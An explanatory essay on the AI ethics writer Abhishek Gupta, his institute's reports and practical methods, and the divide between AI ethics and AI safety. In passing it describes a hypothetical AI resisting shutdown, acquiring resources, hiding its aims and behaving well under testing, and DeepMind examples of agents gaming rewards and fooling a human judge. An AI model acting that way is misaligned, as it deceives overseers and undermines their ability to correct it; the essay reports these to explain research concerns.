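# Abhishek Gupta on AI ethics practice, AI safety and long-term risk

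## Who was Abhishek Gupta, and what separates AI ethics from AI safety?

Abhishek Gupta (1992–2024) was a machine learning engineer and writer on AI ethics. He co-founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI), a non-profit that explains the social effects of artificial intelligence to the public, and led its *State of AI Ethics* reports from 2020 to 2022. Most of his work dealt with harms from AI systems already in use, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and carbon emissions. During the same years, other researchers in the field called AI safety worried about systems capable enough to cause a catastrophe or escape human control. Gupta's view of those worries is hard to establish, even though he wrote a great deal, because the word "safe" appears throughout his work, often in a broader sense, and other people wrote much of what carries his name.

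### Gupta's career

Gupta grew up in India and graduated in computer science from McGill University in Montreal in 2015. He worked as a software engineer at Ericsson and then as a machine learning engineer at Microsoft, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *In Memoriam* (2024). He turned to ethics while working on a startup, where he was building software to predict the outcomes of mental health treatment when he was invited to the United Nations' 2017 AI for Good summit. In *Exploring the ethical implications of AI*, a profile for McGill's alumni magazine, Akif (2019) reports that Gupta came away thinking one startup could make a small impact, but "the bigger crisis emerging was this ...".

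That year he began holding public meetups in Montreal. Participants did assigned reading beforehand, discussed it in small groups, then came back together to compare notes. Gupta thought that too many important debates about AI were happening in private, and that public events on the subject were mostly lectures. By March 2019, Akif reports, the meetups had drawn more than 1,400 people, including schoolteachers and doctoral students. When the Montreal Declaration, a set of ethical guidelines for AI developers, opened for public consultation in November 2017, Gupta quickly organised seven meetings to go through its seven principles.

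MAIEI grew out of these evenings and launched in May 2018. Gupta founded it with Renjie Butalid, who was working at McGill's centre for entrepreneurship at the time. Butalid recalls in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Open Letter* (2024) that he had advised Gupta to build an organisation around the community and let the money follow. Butalid ran operations and fundraising, and Gupta was the public face. The institute's stated mission is "democratizing AI ethics literacy". Explaining the founding to Akif, Gupta said there was interest in AI ethics, "but it was mostly talk and very little action". He wanted tools that people could apply to their work immediately. An early one was a framework for checking mental health apps, which he developed with the psychologist Carl Mörch.

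He did all this alongside a full-time job. At Microsoft, where he still worked in February 2022, he sat on the Responsible AI Board of the division that wrote software for the company's large customers. He then moved to Boston Consulting Group (BCG), where he advised clients on setting up responsible AI programmes. He also chaired the working group behind the Software Carbon Intensity specification at the Green Software Foundation, an industry body. The specification, now an ISO standard, is a way of stating a program's carbon emissions per unit of use. He was also a fellow of UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research. The Software Freedom Conservancy's *Speaker*, a 2024 speaker biography, gives his subject there as national security and technology.

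UNIDIR's page *Abhishek Gupta* also lists his membership of the AI Safety Institute Consortium at NIST, the US standards agency. His membership is evidence that he had contact with government AI safety work, but it doesn't show which risks he ranked first. Gupta died in India on 30 September 2024, aged 31.

### What the two fields study

In a November 2022 talk, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently started working on AI safety for OpenAI, said that a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant nearly the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities despise each other. Häggström (2024) opens *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* with this story and considers it only somewhat exaggerated. Both fields study AI's consequences for society and how to make them good. Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly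 on the safety side, sees the difference as one of emphasis and a division of labour. AI ethics researchers tend to study issues raised by present-day technology, such as bias, deepfakes, intellectual property, privacy and energy use. AI safety researchers mainly study what happens once AI is powerful enough to rival humanity for control.

A hiring model is a typical problem for AI ethics. Suppose a company trains a model on ten years of its own hiring decisions and uses it to rank new applicants. The model learns to predict whom the company's managers would have picked. If those managers tended to pass over women, the model will give low scores to applications that resemble the ones they rejected. Deleting the entry for sex doesn't fix this, because other entries, such as a women's college or a gap in employment, carry some of the same information. The model may still predict the managers'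 choices very accurately. The rejected applicants are harmed, often without knowing why they were rejected. An ethics researcher will want to know how large the disparity between men and women is, who is responsible for it, and whether the company should use such a tool at all.

The standard illustration in AI safety is a system far more capable than any human, with the goal of producing as many paperclips as possible. Häggström explains the worry by separating final goals, which a system pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which are steps on the way. Almost any final goal is compatible with great intelligence, so being clever would not lead the system to care about people. Certain instrumental goals also help with nearly every final goal. The system can't make paperclips if it is switched off, so it has reason to resist that. It also has reason to acquire resources, because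 they let it make more paperclips, and to hide these aims while it is still weak. The argument doesn't assume that the system is malicious. Häggström concedes that the argument is not a mathematical theorem, but says it has stood up to more than a decade of scrutiny.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend, and the paperclip system is an exaggerated example of its failure. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that alignment is sometimes counted as a third camp and sometimes as part of either ethics or safety. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, for instance from weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over AI. Existential risk is narrower, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A cyberattack that closed hospitals across a continent would be catastrophic but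 not existential, because humanity would recover. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

The fields also explain failure differently. Roytburg and Miller (2025) write in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that AI safety researchers often trace failure to a badly specified objective, while AI ethics researchers trace it to institutions and histories of inequality that a system encodes and scales up. The hiring model fits either explanation, but the two lead to different repairs. One can say that "predict our past choices" was the wrong objective, or that the company had discriminated for ten years and then automated the practice.

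To measure how separate the two communities are, Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by their keywords and mapped who wrote with whom. About 83% of collaborations stayed inside one field, but just over half of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had used vocabulary from both. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model grade 3,555 papers on how far each engaged with the other field, and checked a sample of the grades by hand. They put 95.4% of the papers under "disengagement", and only 32 papers tried to discredit the other side. On this evidence, the quarrel that Aaronson joked about is rare in the research literature.

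### Near-term, long-term and the "false binary"

Häggström wants people to drop the popular shorthand that labels AI ethics "near-term" and AI safety "long-term". In 2020, the most ambitious forecast available put the median date for transformative AI three decades away, but by 2024 many estimates had fallen to single-digit years. He thinks it invites confusion to call something "long-term" when many leading experts think it may happen this decade.

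In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) object to the labels "near-term" and "long-term". They argue that "near-term" is inaccurate because bias and discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future, and that it can make the people who work on these problems sound short-sighted. "Long-term", they say, can sound self-congratulatory. They also object to "ethics" and "safety" as labels, because protecting future generations is itself an ethical position and biased policing software is a safety issue for the people it harms.

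They mainly object to what they call a "false binary". In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers who also work on the social risks of AI replied that the letter focused on speculative dangers and ignored harms the industry was already causing. Two caricatures circulate in such disputes. In one, ethics people care mainly about social harms and dismiss progress in AI as hype. In the other, alignment people care mainly about extinction, treat it as a technical problem, and are motivated by effective altruism, a movement to do the most good with the means available, and by longtermism, the view that people in the far future matter as much as people now.

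The caricatures obscure a real disagreement, and Bristow and colleagues trace much of it to differing estimates of how likely AI agents are to get beyond human control. AI safety researchers generally expect that agents beyond human control will become possible if the technology keeps developing, while AI ethics researchers generally consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. Arguments about urgency, money and regulation stem partly from these estimates and partly from differing values. But people don't always hold the full set of views associated with one camp. Someone can doubt that machines will ever go rogue and still fear what terrorists might do with a powerful model that anyone can download. Both communities also want robust regulation and think that technology companies usually fail to take their responsibilities seriously. So although Gupta's career places him among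 AI ethics practitioners, it doesn't establish what he thought about loss of control.

### How to read Gupta's record

The State of AI Ethics Report is a collective work, although UNIDIR credits Gupta as "the author". The last volume published in his lifetime, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, acknowledges nineteen contributors besides the staff, and most of its roughly 300 pages summarise research and journalism by people outside the institute. Gupta's name is on four kinds of text, and some are much better evidence of his opinions than others.

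The best evidence of Gupta's own views is what he signed or said alone. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) has a group of essays under the heading "From the Founder's Desk", with the line "Original article by Abhishek Gupta". His founder's notes and remarks to interviewers are also evidence, although a founder's note mostly describes the report's contents. In the institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), for example, he calls the volume his team's "humble attempt at curating" what they found most insightful. But a few lines earlier he remarks that discussions of AI ethics dwell heavily on the Western world, which we can take as his own view.

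Readers can tell from Gupta's co-written texts which positions he put his name to, but seldom which sentences he wrote or how much weight he gave them. An example is the report on publication norms for AI research by Gupta, Lanteigne and Heath (2020), which drew on staff analysis and public workshops. Even careful writers sometimes credit joint work to Gupta alone. Akif introduces a line about "ethical, safe and inclusive applications" with "Gupta explains", though it comes from an article Gupta wrote with Fenwick McKelvey of Concordia University.

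The institute's newsletter, *The AI Ethics Brief*, is usually written as "we". As founder and director, Gupta was responsible for what MAIEI published, so these statements are fair evidence of his organisation's position but weaker evidence of what he believed. MAIEI continued publishing after he died, including its Volume 7 in November 2025, and nothing written after his death is evidence of his beliefs.

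The summaries of other people's work are the easiest to misread. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics June 2020* (2020) includes an unsigned summary of a paper on robot rights, with a passage about how talk of an imaginary future draws attention away from people whom AI is harming today. The passage is part of a summary of someone else's argument, so it is weak evidence that Gupta thought long-term risk a distraction. A note at the front says that the volume mixes summary with "insights from the research staff", and the text doesn't mark which is which. The institute included a paper because it thought the paper worth reading, which did not amount to endorsement.

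Volumes 5 and 6 are easier to use because they label the short news summaries as Gupta's. In Volume 6, these summaries have three parts, "What happened", "Why it matters" and "Between the lines". The last is normally his own comment, and in an item on autonomous weapons he writes in the first person ("I don't believe"). The heading alone doesn't show that Gupta is speaking, because a longer research summary about the US census in the same volume also ends with "Between the lines", and the speaker there is evidently someone else, a researcher who uses census data.

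Where Gupta wrote nothing on a question, any conclusion drawn from his choice of projects about what he thought worth his time should be labelled as an inference. His choices do not show that he rejected the topics he left out. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that three quarters of AI ethics papers never refer to AI safety, so an ethics practitioner who does not discuss extinction is doing what most of the field does. The six volumes he led also could not respond to the dispute in the form most readers now know, because Volume 6 came out nine months before ChatGPT and thirteen months before the open letter of March 2023.

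## What did "safe" mean in his practical work?

Gupta usually wrote "safe" as part of the phrase "ethical, safe, and inclusive". He never defines it in the four of his essays that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reprinted in Volume 5, but his examples make the meaning fairly clear. A safe system keeps working, or fails gently, when its surroundings change, a component breaks or someone attacks it. He pairs the word with reliability, and in his view a system that learns from the world should stay close to its intended operating limits. An engineer might call a bridge or a payment system safe in much the same sense.

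### Planning for failure

In his essay on resiliency, Gupta writes "Systems will fail!" and adds that this is no criticism of the people who build them. His main remedy is a failover mechanism, a second pathway that takes over when the first one breaks. Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort arriving patients by urgency, and the model starts producing strange scores. Staff take it offline and switch to a fixed set of rules until the engineers find the fault. The rules are cruder than the model but predictable, and they keep the queue moving. Gupta considers failover an ethical measure as well as a technical one because some people depend heavily on the service.

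Abitbol (2020), in *The Ethics of AI in Medtech*, asked Gupta how a medical software company should go about this. Gupta thought that when a patient is unlike any in the training data, guardrails that make the model decline to answer are almost always better than a guess that might be wrong, especially in medicine. He also worried that clinicians who get good advice from a system most days may stop questioning it, which would leave little point in having them check the output. He called this "atrophy of skills". He borrowed a rule of thumb from cybersecurity that protective measures become ten times more expensive at each later stage of development.

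The interview also shows how much his three adjectives overlap. A team cleaning its data may delete every record with a missing age. If members of a minority were less willing to give their age, this removes many of their records, and the model will predict badly for that group. In a medical product, those bad predictions are both a bias problem and a safety problem.

### Security and privacy

*Green Lighting ML* (Gupta and Galinkin, 2020), a short workshop paper, starts with the handoff of a machine learning model from the data scientists who build it to the infrastructure engineers who run it for customers. The data scientists know what the model learned from and where it may be weak. The engineers monitor whether the service is up and can handle the load, and they know general security practice, but they often don't know how machine learning models can be attacked. If the data scientists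 don't pass on what they know, nobody defends the weak points. The paper cites a survey by Microsoft researchers of 28 companies, ten of them in cybersecurity, which found that 22 did nothing to secure their machine learning systems.

Security engineers traditionally protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. Gupta and Galinkin apply confidentiality to data, and integrity and availability to models. For a bank's loan model, confidentiality means outsiders can't use the model's answers to reconstruct the records of past applicants. Integrity means nobody can tamper with the model or craft an application that causes a wrong score. Availability means the bank gets an answer when it needs one. Gupta and Galinkin also want to prevent people from copying the model.

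Builders could already describe their models and datasets on standard forms, but few did. Gupta and Galinkin suspect that the forms take too much manual work for too little reward, though they don't test this explanation. Software teams already use tools that automatically test each change to a program and show a green light if it passes, and Gupta and Galinkin propose adding privacy and security tests to those tools. An engineer could then see the result without reading a long document, though a green light would cover only the tests that somebody had thought to write. They had not built a prototype or developed a method of scoring a model's risk, and left both to future work.

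### Accountability and the risk matrix

In January 2021 Gupta's Montreal AI Ethics Institute sent recommendations to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US commission that had drafted guidance on responsible AI for government agencies. The recommendations, *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021), draw on staff analysis and a public workshop. Gupta signed the introduction, and the rest uses "we" for the institute.

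Much of the advice concerns who must do what. Agencies should name the individuals in charge, so that those people can prepare and the public can follow their progress. Budgets should have a mandatory line for responsible AI. Teams should also measure how fast they recover from an ethical failure, just as engineers measure how fast they restore a broken service. If someone finds bias in an internal language model, the recovery time lasts until the team has delivered a corrected version and new guidance to everyone who builds on it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute also wanted a shared database of problems and fixes, modelled on the public catalogues of software vulnerabilities, so that agencies could avoid repeating each other's mistakes.

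The risk-prioritization matrix is for teams that put off ethics work because there seems to be too much of it. A manager places possible "Responsible AI violations", such as bias or a breach of privacy, on a grid according to how likely and how severe they would be, and starts with the worst. Cybersecurity teams already used such grids. The institute called its version "empirically-driven" because managers would base the placements on records of what had gone wrong in other projects, and teams would review afterwards whether the ranking had been useful.

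The institute gave no numerical scale, so the numbers in this example are invented. A bank scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. Its loan model turns down qualified applicants from one neighbourhood too often. This happens every week (5) and does serious but limited harm (3), for a score of 15. A corrupted data feed could also mark every borrower as in default, leading the bank to call in all their loans. That is very unlikely (1) but would be ruinous (5), for a score of 5, so the bank fixes the bias first.

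But the order depends heavily on the scale. Suppose the biased model harms 200 people a year, while the data failure would harm 100,000 and has a 1% chance of happening each year. The data failure then has 1,000 expected victims a year, five times as many as the bias, so the order reverses. A severity scale that stops at 5 hides this. Incident records don't help much either, because they don't include failures that have never happened. A matrix of this kind therefore works best for recurring harms and worst for the unprecedented disasters that concern many AI safety researchers.

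The Montreal AI Ethics Institute did consider rare, severe errors. It warned the commission that AI systems smooth out small errors "while making larger, more catastrophic errors much more likely", and recommended a "bug bounty" programme to collect reports of failures. It also advised teams to hold "pre-mortems", in which they imagine the worst outcomes before a project starts, and agencies to have clear ways to deactivate a failing system and backup modes that work without the AI. Switching to a backup can also be dangerous. The institute cited Air France Flight 447, which crashed after the automated system disengaged and left an ill-prepared crew in control.

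### Trade-offs and monitoring

Some harms are side effects of a product doing what its owner wants. In a Volume 5 essay, Gupta imagines a platform that earns money from advertising. Endless scrolling keeps people on the page, and personal data makes the advertisements more effective, so both raise revenue. But users lose time to the scrolling and privacy to the data collection.

Gupta tells the team to write such trade-offs down, including indirect effects, which he thinks cause much of the harm because nobody has built safeguards against them. The team should then check each design decision against its original goals, since a project can drift from them as details are decided. Sometimes a redesign removes the conflict. He notes that LinkedIn once improved its recommendations without further probing for personal data by asking users to recommend job postings to their contacts. Gupta offers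 no rule for deciding who should give way when a redesign can't remove the conflict.

For the trade-offs that remain, he recommends setting thresholds for acceptable behaviour and monitoring the system constantly, because an AI system and its users keep changing after launch. The platform might set a limit on how long someone scrolls without stopping, and suggest a walk once they pass it. Each trade-off on the list should have a remedy, so that people know what to do when the monitoring finds a problem. This advice is practical, but it lets the company choose its own threshold, and a company that makes money from scrolling has a reason to choose a high one.

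In another essay, Gupta describes a content moderation system that its owner updates every quarter. Words can become hate speech within weeks, so the system misses a growing share of it between updates. He writes that a system that adapts slowly can "become misaligned with objectives". He means that it has fallen out of date, although the wording resembles that of AI alignment. His remedies are to consult the affected communities, build infrastructure to replace a faulty model quickly, and employ internal red teams that try to break the system before someone else does.

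### Sustainability

Gupta applied the same habit of measuring and disclosing to environmental harm. *SECure* (Gupta, Lanteigne and Kingsley, 2020) proposed a four-pillar certificate for the social and environmental effects of AI systems. The first pillar is compute-efficient machine learning, or compressing models so that they need less computing power but lose little accuracy. This saves energy and lets people without expensive hardware do research. The second is federated learning, in which a model trains on users' own devices and the data stays there, so no central store can leak. Gupta and his co-authors thought this might lower emissions too, but conceded that a large data centre with clean power could emit less.

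The third pillar is data sovereignty, people's control over how, why and for how long others use their data. It includes the right to withdraw consent, which is hard to honour in machine learning because removing one person's influence on a model usually means retraining it. The fourth is the certificate, which would let buyers compare products and is modelled on the LEED label for green buildings. Gupta and colleagues wanted each certificate to state which parts of the system the assessor had examined. It would also expire quickly, because a system that keeps learning may soon differ from the one that passed.

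Gupta's essay *The Imperative for Sustainable AI Systems*, which won the online magazine The Gradient's first essay prize in 2021, counts social justice as part of sustainability. He argues that very large models need data and computing power that only rich organisations can afford. These organisations' better products attract more users, who supply more data for the next model, and smaller firms and universities fall further behind. Large models also tend to involve biased data and leak memorised personal information. Building ever larger models therefore causes both the emissions and the concentration of power, and he thinks smaller models would often be good enough. For one speech recognition model he cites, half of the training emissions came from the last 0.3 of improvement in word error rate.

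He asked developers to record the energy their systems use and to treat carbon as a core requirement, like function and cost. But he acknowledged that there was still no certificate or standard way to report the environmental impact of software. His working group at the Green Software Foundation was writing one. The formula in the Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification* is:

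SCI = (E × I + M) / R

- E is the energy the software uses, in kilowatt-hours, including energy for hardware that it reserves but leaves idle.
- I is the carbon intensity of the local electricity supply, the emissions per kilowatt-hour.
- M is the software's share of the emissions from making and disposing of the hardware. If a machine has 1,000 kg of such emissions and lasts four years, a program that reserves all of it for one hour accounts for about 28 g.
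- R is the functional unit, such as a user, a query or a training run. In the calculation it is the number of those units.

A hypothetical chatbot answers a million queries using 1,000 kWh of electricity. At 0.4 kg of CO2 per kWh, that produces 400 kg. Its share of the emissions from hardware adds 100 kg, for a total of 500 kg and a score of 0.5 g per query. If the operator moves the work to a region where electricity produces only 0.1 kg per kWh, the score falls to 0.2 g. Buying carbon offsets would not change the score, because under the specification only avoided emissions can lower it.

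The score is a rate, so it can improve while total emissions grow, and somebody who cares about the climate needs both figures. If the chatbot's owner halves the score to 0.25 g but queries increase tenfold, emissions rise from 500 kg to 2,500 kg.

The specification became an international standard on 22 March 2024 as ISO/IEC's *Information technology. Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) specification* (2024), which remains current. According to the Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification Achieves ISO Standard Status*, ISO adopted version 1.0, and the foundation has since released version 1.1.

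The Green Software Foundation added an extension for AI after Gupta's death. According to its *How do you measure AI's carbon footprint?*, experts from more than 20 organisations met for workshops in early 2025, and the foundation ratified the extension that December. Navveen Balani of Accenture and Henry Richardson of WattTime led the work. The foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified* describes a provider score, for developing and training a model, and a consumer score, for running it, so that each party answers for the emissions it can reduce. The functional unit for language models can be a token, roughly a fragment of a word, and the extension also covers AI agents. The foundation planned to submit the extension to ISO in the second quarter of 2026, according to the schedule in its *Measure AI's Carbon Footprint with Purpose*.

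### Use for advanced AI

Several of Gupta's methods would be useful for powerful systems, though carbon accounting can't show whether such a system is dangerous. Protecting a model from theft matters more when a thief could do great damage with it. Red teams can look for dangerous abilities as well as ordinary faults. His advice to set a threshold and attach a remedy would suit an AI agent that acts on its own. A company could suspend the agent whenever it tries to enter a computer system without permission. Certificates that state their scope and expire quickly would suit models that change every few months.

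These methods don't address the part of alignment that deals with unintended goals. The adversary in Gupta's texts is a person who games or attacks the system, and the other dangers are faults, neglect and change. None of his methods reveals which goal a model has learned, or trains it to have the intended one. A system with a reason to hide its aims, like the paperclip maker, could behave well whenever someone tested it, and so get its green light and stay under every threshold. A shutdown mechanism would help only as long as the system could not stop people from using it.

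The Montreal AI Ethics Institute asked the commission for public communication to dispel "unwarranted misrepresentations of superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than humans, which it considered "distant and perhaps unlikely". It did so because workshop participants had noticed that the commission's guidance didn't deal with the subject. The institute's view of superintelligence helps to explain why the recommendations are about deployed systems.

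## What did the State of AI Ethics reports say about safety and long-term risk?

The institute's January 2021 advice to the US commission dealt with superintelligence in half a sentence. Its State of AI Ethics reports covered long-term risk at greater length, but mostly in summaries of other people's work, and Gupta's signed notes hardly discuss it. The chapters on "risk" were largely about security, and Volume 3 was the last to include them.

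### Superintelligence in Volume 1

The chapter "The Future of AI Ethics" in Volume 1 (June 2020) includes a summary of *How to Know if Artificial Intelligence is About to Destroy Civilization*, a magazine article by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni. He was looking for canaries in the coal mine, meaning advances that would warn us that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, was getting close. The summary lists four: systems that turn broad goals into learning problems by themselves, fully self-driving cars, AI that can really replace doctors, and machines that can answer complex questions in conversation.

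An unnamed summariser at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute wrote that newcomers often think existential risk is immediate and others dismiss it completely, but that there is "a middle path". The institute called Etzioni's test "a meaningful approach to reasoning about existential risk". Chatbots now routinely answer complex questions and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, so anyone who accepted the test in 2020 has reason to pay attention.

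A longer summary in the same chapter covers an economics paper on steering progress in AI. Employers pay for labour only while it is worth more than it costs, so if superintelligent machines could do all work more cheaply, wages might fall below what people need to live. The summariser compares this to the fate of oxen once machines could plough, and writes that it would raise "questions of human survival". This could happen without anyone losing control of a machine. In the summary's economic counterpart to the paperclip maker, displaced workers lose control over resources, and so over their own lives, as inequality grows.

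According to this summary, estimates for the arrival of superintelligence ran from the next decade to the second half of the century, and "it behooves us to give some thought" to the implications. Seven months later, in its advice to the commission, the institute was more dismissive. The institute may have changed its mind, but I think the summariser was more likely following the economist's view.

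Volume 1 also contains the robot rights summary, with its complaint about "imaginary" future problems, so a reader could quote the volume for either side. The summaries have no bylines, and the catalogue entry for Gupta, Lanteigne and colleagues' *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* lists nine authors.

### Replacing one dividing line with four

"The Future of AI Ethics" opens with a summary of *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, a paper by Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute had already published the summary on its website on 9 March 2020, as *Research summary* (2020). The web version has an extra opening paragraph, which describes the paper as "much needed" in a "polarized" community. Neither version names the person who wrote the summary.

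Prunkl and Whittlestone noticed that "near-term" and "long-term" each bundle several things together. People call an issue near-term when it involves today's technology, has immediate consequences and is fairly well understood. They call it long-term when it involves much more advanced AI, lies far in the future and could be severe. But plenty of issues have some features from each list. Prunkl and Whittlestone therefore proposed asking four separate questions about any piece of research:

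- **Capabilities:** does it concern systems like today's, or far more capable ones?
- **Impacts:** will the consequences come soon, or play out over a very long time?
- **Certainty:** do we understand the problem well, or is it still speculative?
- **Extremity:** does the research deal with harms of every size, or only with very large ones?

Each question has a range of answers rather than two. This helps with issues like carbon emissions, which interested Gupta. Emissions from training a model are near-term in that the models already exist and we can measure the electricity used, but long-term in their impacts, because the carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. A single division between near-term and long-term issues can't capture both. Prunkl and Whittlestone also worried that researchers neglect problems in the middle. The summary mentions international security, race relations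 and power as areas where AI may have long-term effects.

Answering the four questions can clear up misunderstandings, but it can't settle the main disagreement. Two researchers could place loss of control at the same point on all four scales and still disagree about how much funding it deserves. They could also disagree about how likely it is, which Bristow and colleagues consider a major source of the dispute.

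In its own comments, the institute said it "really appreciated" getting "concrete language and tools" for discussing each other's work, and that a similar approach had helped in its public consultations, including those for the Montreal Declaration. It also called the divide "artificial". This is good evidence that by March 2020 the institute did not want people to have to choose a side.

### What the risk chapters contained

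The "Security and Risk" chapter of Volume 1 is mainly about people who attack AI systems. It describes researchers hacking two family cars, strips of tape that make a stop sign look like a speed limit sign, and insurers' uncertainty about which of these failures to cover. A summary about systems that learn by trial and error uses the word "catastrophic", and its examples are a trading firm's loss of $460 million and the danger autonomous vehicles pose to pedestrians and drivers. These harms are serious, but much smaller than those AI safety researchers usually call catastrophic.

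One summary raises the question of whom a system is "being made safe for". For example, the person attacking a facial recognition system may be a protester trying to hide from it. Making the system harder to fool makes it more secure for the police but also more dangerous for the protester.

The chapter also covers specification gaming, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted. It summarizes an article by researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, who describe an agent that was supposed to put a red block on top of a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block upside down. Another agent was supposed to grasp an object, with a human judging its success through a camera. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, which fooled the judge. The summary calls the problem "very relevant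 and urgent".

Safety researchers would call this an alignment problem, since nobody attacked either system. According to the item on insurance, Gupta had discussed specification gaming in a Fortune article. So he knew about the problem by June 2020 and thought it worth raising in public, even though the methods in the previous section don't address it.

Gupta wrote the introduction to the "Risk" chapter in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics October 2020*, the second volume. He wanted people to judge machine learning systems by their risks, and he thought AI ethics paid too little attention to security. The chapter describes an attack that uses specially chosen inputs to make a model consume far more energy than usual. This slows the model down, which could make a driverless car brake too late. The chapter also describes how researchers work out the shape of a key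 from the sound it makes in a lock.

The item in this chapter that comes closest to long-term risk is a short summary of an article by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that people can control very advanced AI. Yampolskiy argues that we may know a system's goal and still be unable to predict its steps. In the same way, you can predict that a chess grandmaster will beat you, but not which moves they will play. A very capable system could also have options that no human would think of, just as nobody in the tenth century could have listed what people can do today. The summariser concludes that AI could become complex enough to threaten human safety, so AI safety "warrants investigation".

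The item also overstates a result it relies on, from Alonzo Church and Alan Turing. No general method can check every possible program for a given kind of behaviour, but engineers can prove useful properties of particular programs, so the result doesn't show that every advanced AI must be unpredictable.

In his introduction, Gupta repeats this item's point about Church and Turing and says that AI systems are unpredictable in a similar way. He then turns to the "token human" problem, in which a person has to approve a system's output without any real power to question it, and then to driverless cars and security. He applies an argument about machines beyond human understanding to the supervision of machines already in use, and doesn't mention any threat to humanity. The introduction is only two pages long, so I wouldn't read much into the omission.

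Other contributors to Volume 2 were impatient with talk of advanced AI. Rumman Chowdhury, who led responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture, recalled that she used to open her talks with a slide of three things she didn't talk about, including the Terminator and HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Ryan Khurana, a researcher at the institute, wrote that bias and loss of privacy could do great damage without "some mythical" AGI.

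The last risk chapter is in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics January 2021* (2021). Gupta introduced the chapter and summarised *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, Will Hunt's study of AI safety in aviation. Hunt examined whether competition leads companies to cut corners on safety, which is also a common worry about AI laboratories. Erick Galinkin, Gupta's co-author on *Green Lighting ML*, summarised research on how neural networks memorise private information from their training data.

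### EleutherAI in Volume 4

Most of the passages so far summarize work published elsewhere, but Connor Leahy and Stella Biderman wrote theirs for the series. They were leaders of EleutherAI, a volunteer group building openly available counterparts to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Their four-page piece appears near the end of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021), as the first of three "Community-Nominated Spotlights".

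In his founder's note, Gupta gives the theme of their piece as "the complexities of aligning AI to human values". These complexities are fairly easy to see in language models. Training rewards them for predicting the next word in text people have written, and people write lies and abuse as well as good advice. Developers who want honest, considerate answers have to add that aim separately and decide whose idea of considerate to use.

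Gupta mentions the piece alongside the other two spotlights, one on bringing people from marginalised groups into the AI workforce and one on building AI for the right purpose. He writes that all three come from "members of our community". He thus presents alignment as an ordinary part of AI ethics, and doesn't mention extinction or a rival camp.

In May 2021 Leahy and Biderman joined Gupta on a panel about what was next for AI ethics, along with the philosopher Soraj Hongladarom and Alexa Hagerty, an anthropologist at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Gupta was evidently willing to share a platform with people who worked on alignment or at an institute for existential risk. That doesn't mean he agreed with them, since the panel was partly a way to promote Volume 4, which Hongladarom and Hagerty had also written for.

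Volume 4 also returned to the divide between near-term and long-term concerns. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas summarised their paper, *Bridging the Gap*, which argues for an "incompletely theorized agreement" on AI policy, in which people agree on a policy while setting aside their different reasons for it. For example, two people who disagree about superintelligence could both support a law requiring companies to report AI failures, one because biased systems are hurting people now and the other because small failures could give warning of a disaster.

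### From risk to environment and geopolitics

Volumes 4, 5 and 6 had no risk chapter. Some of the material went into "Outside the Boxes", the chapter for miscellaneous topics, where Gupta summarised a paper on AI safety and stability among the great powers. In his founder's note, he listed it with the environmental impact of algorithms and the management of gig workers.

Coverage of the environment, by contrast, grew. Volumes 1 and 2 had included a summary about measuring the energy use of machine learning in "Outside the Boxes". In Volume 5, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2021) gave the environment, geopolitics and creativity their own chapters. Gupta explained that these were "emergent areas" that people had explored too little. Asim Hussain, who chaired the Green Software Foundation, introduced the environment chapter. The geopolitics chapter dealt with chipmaking, surveillance and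 competition between China and the United States. Rivalry between great powers is also a concern in AI safety, so the report still covered large-scale danger without the risk chapters.

| Volume | Main themes | Risk chapter? | Passages on advanced AI, safety or long-term risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, June 2020 | Bias, disinformation, jobs, law, privacy | Yes | Near- and long-term research, superintelligence, signs of AGI, specification gaming (unsigned summaries) |
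| 2, October 2020 | AI and society, bias, disinformation, labour, privacy | Yes | Unpredictable AI (unsigned summary, discussed by Gupta); "mythical" AGI (Khurana's own view) |
| 3, January 2021 | Injustice, discrimination, labour, misinformation, privacy, social media | Yes | AI safety in aviation (Gupta's summary) |
| 4, April 2021 | Ethical AI, fairness, humans and technology, privacy | No | Alignment (original piece by Leahy and Biderman); near- and long-term policy (Stix and Maas on their own paper); great powers (Gupta's summary) |
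| 5, July 2021 | Creativity, environment, geopolitics | No | Common fallacies about AI (Gupta's summary) |
| 6, February 2022 | Governance, law, privacy, bias, social media, trends | No | A DeepMind paper on AGI, limits of AI safety tools (Gupta's summaries) |

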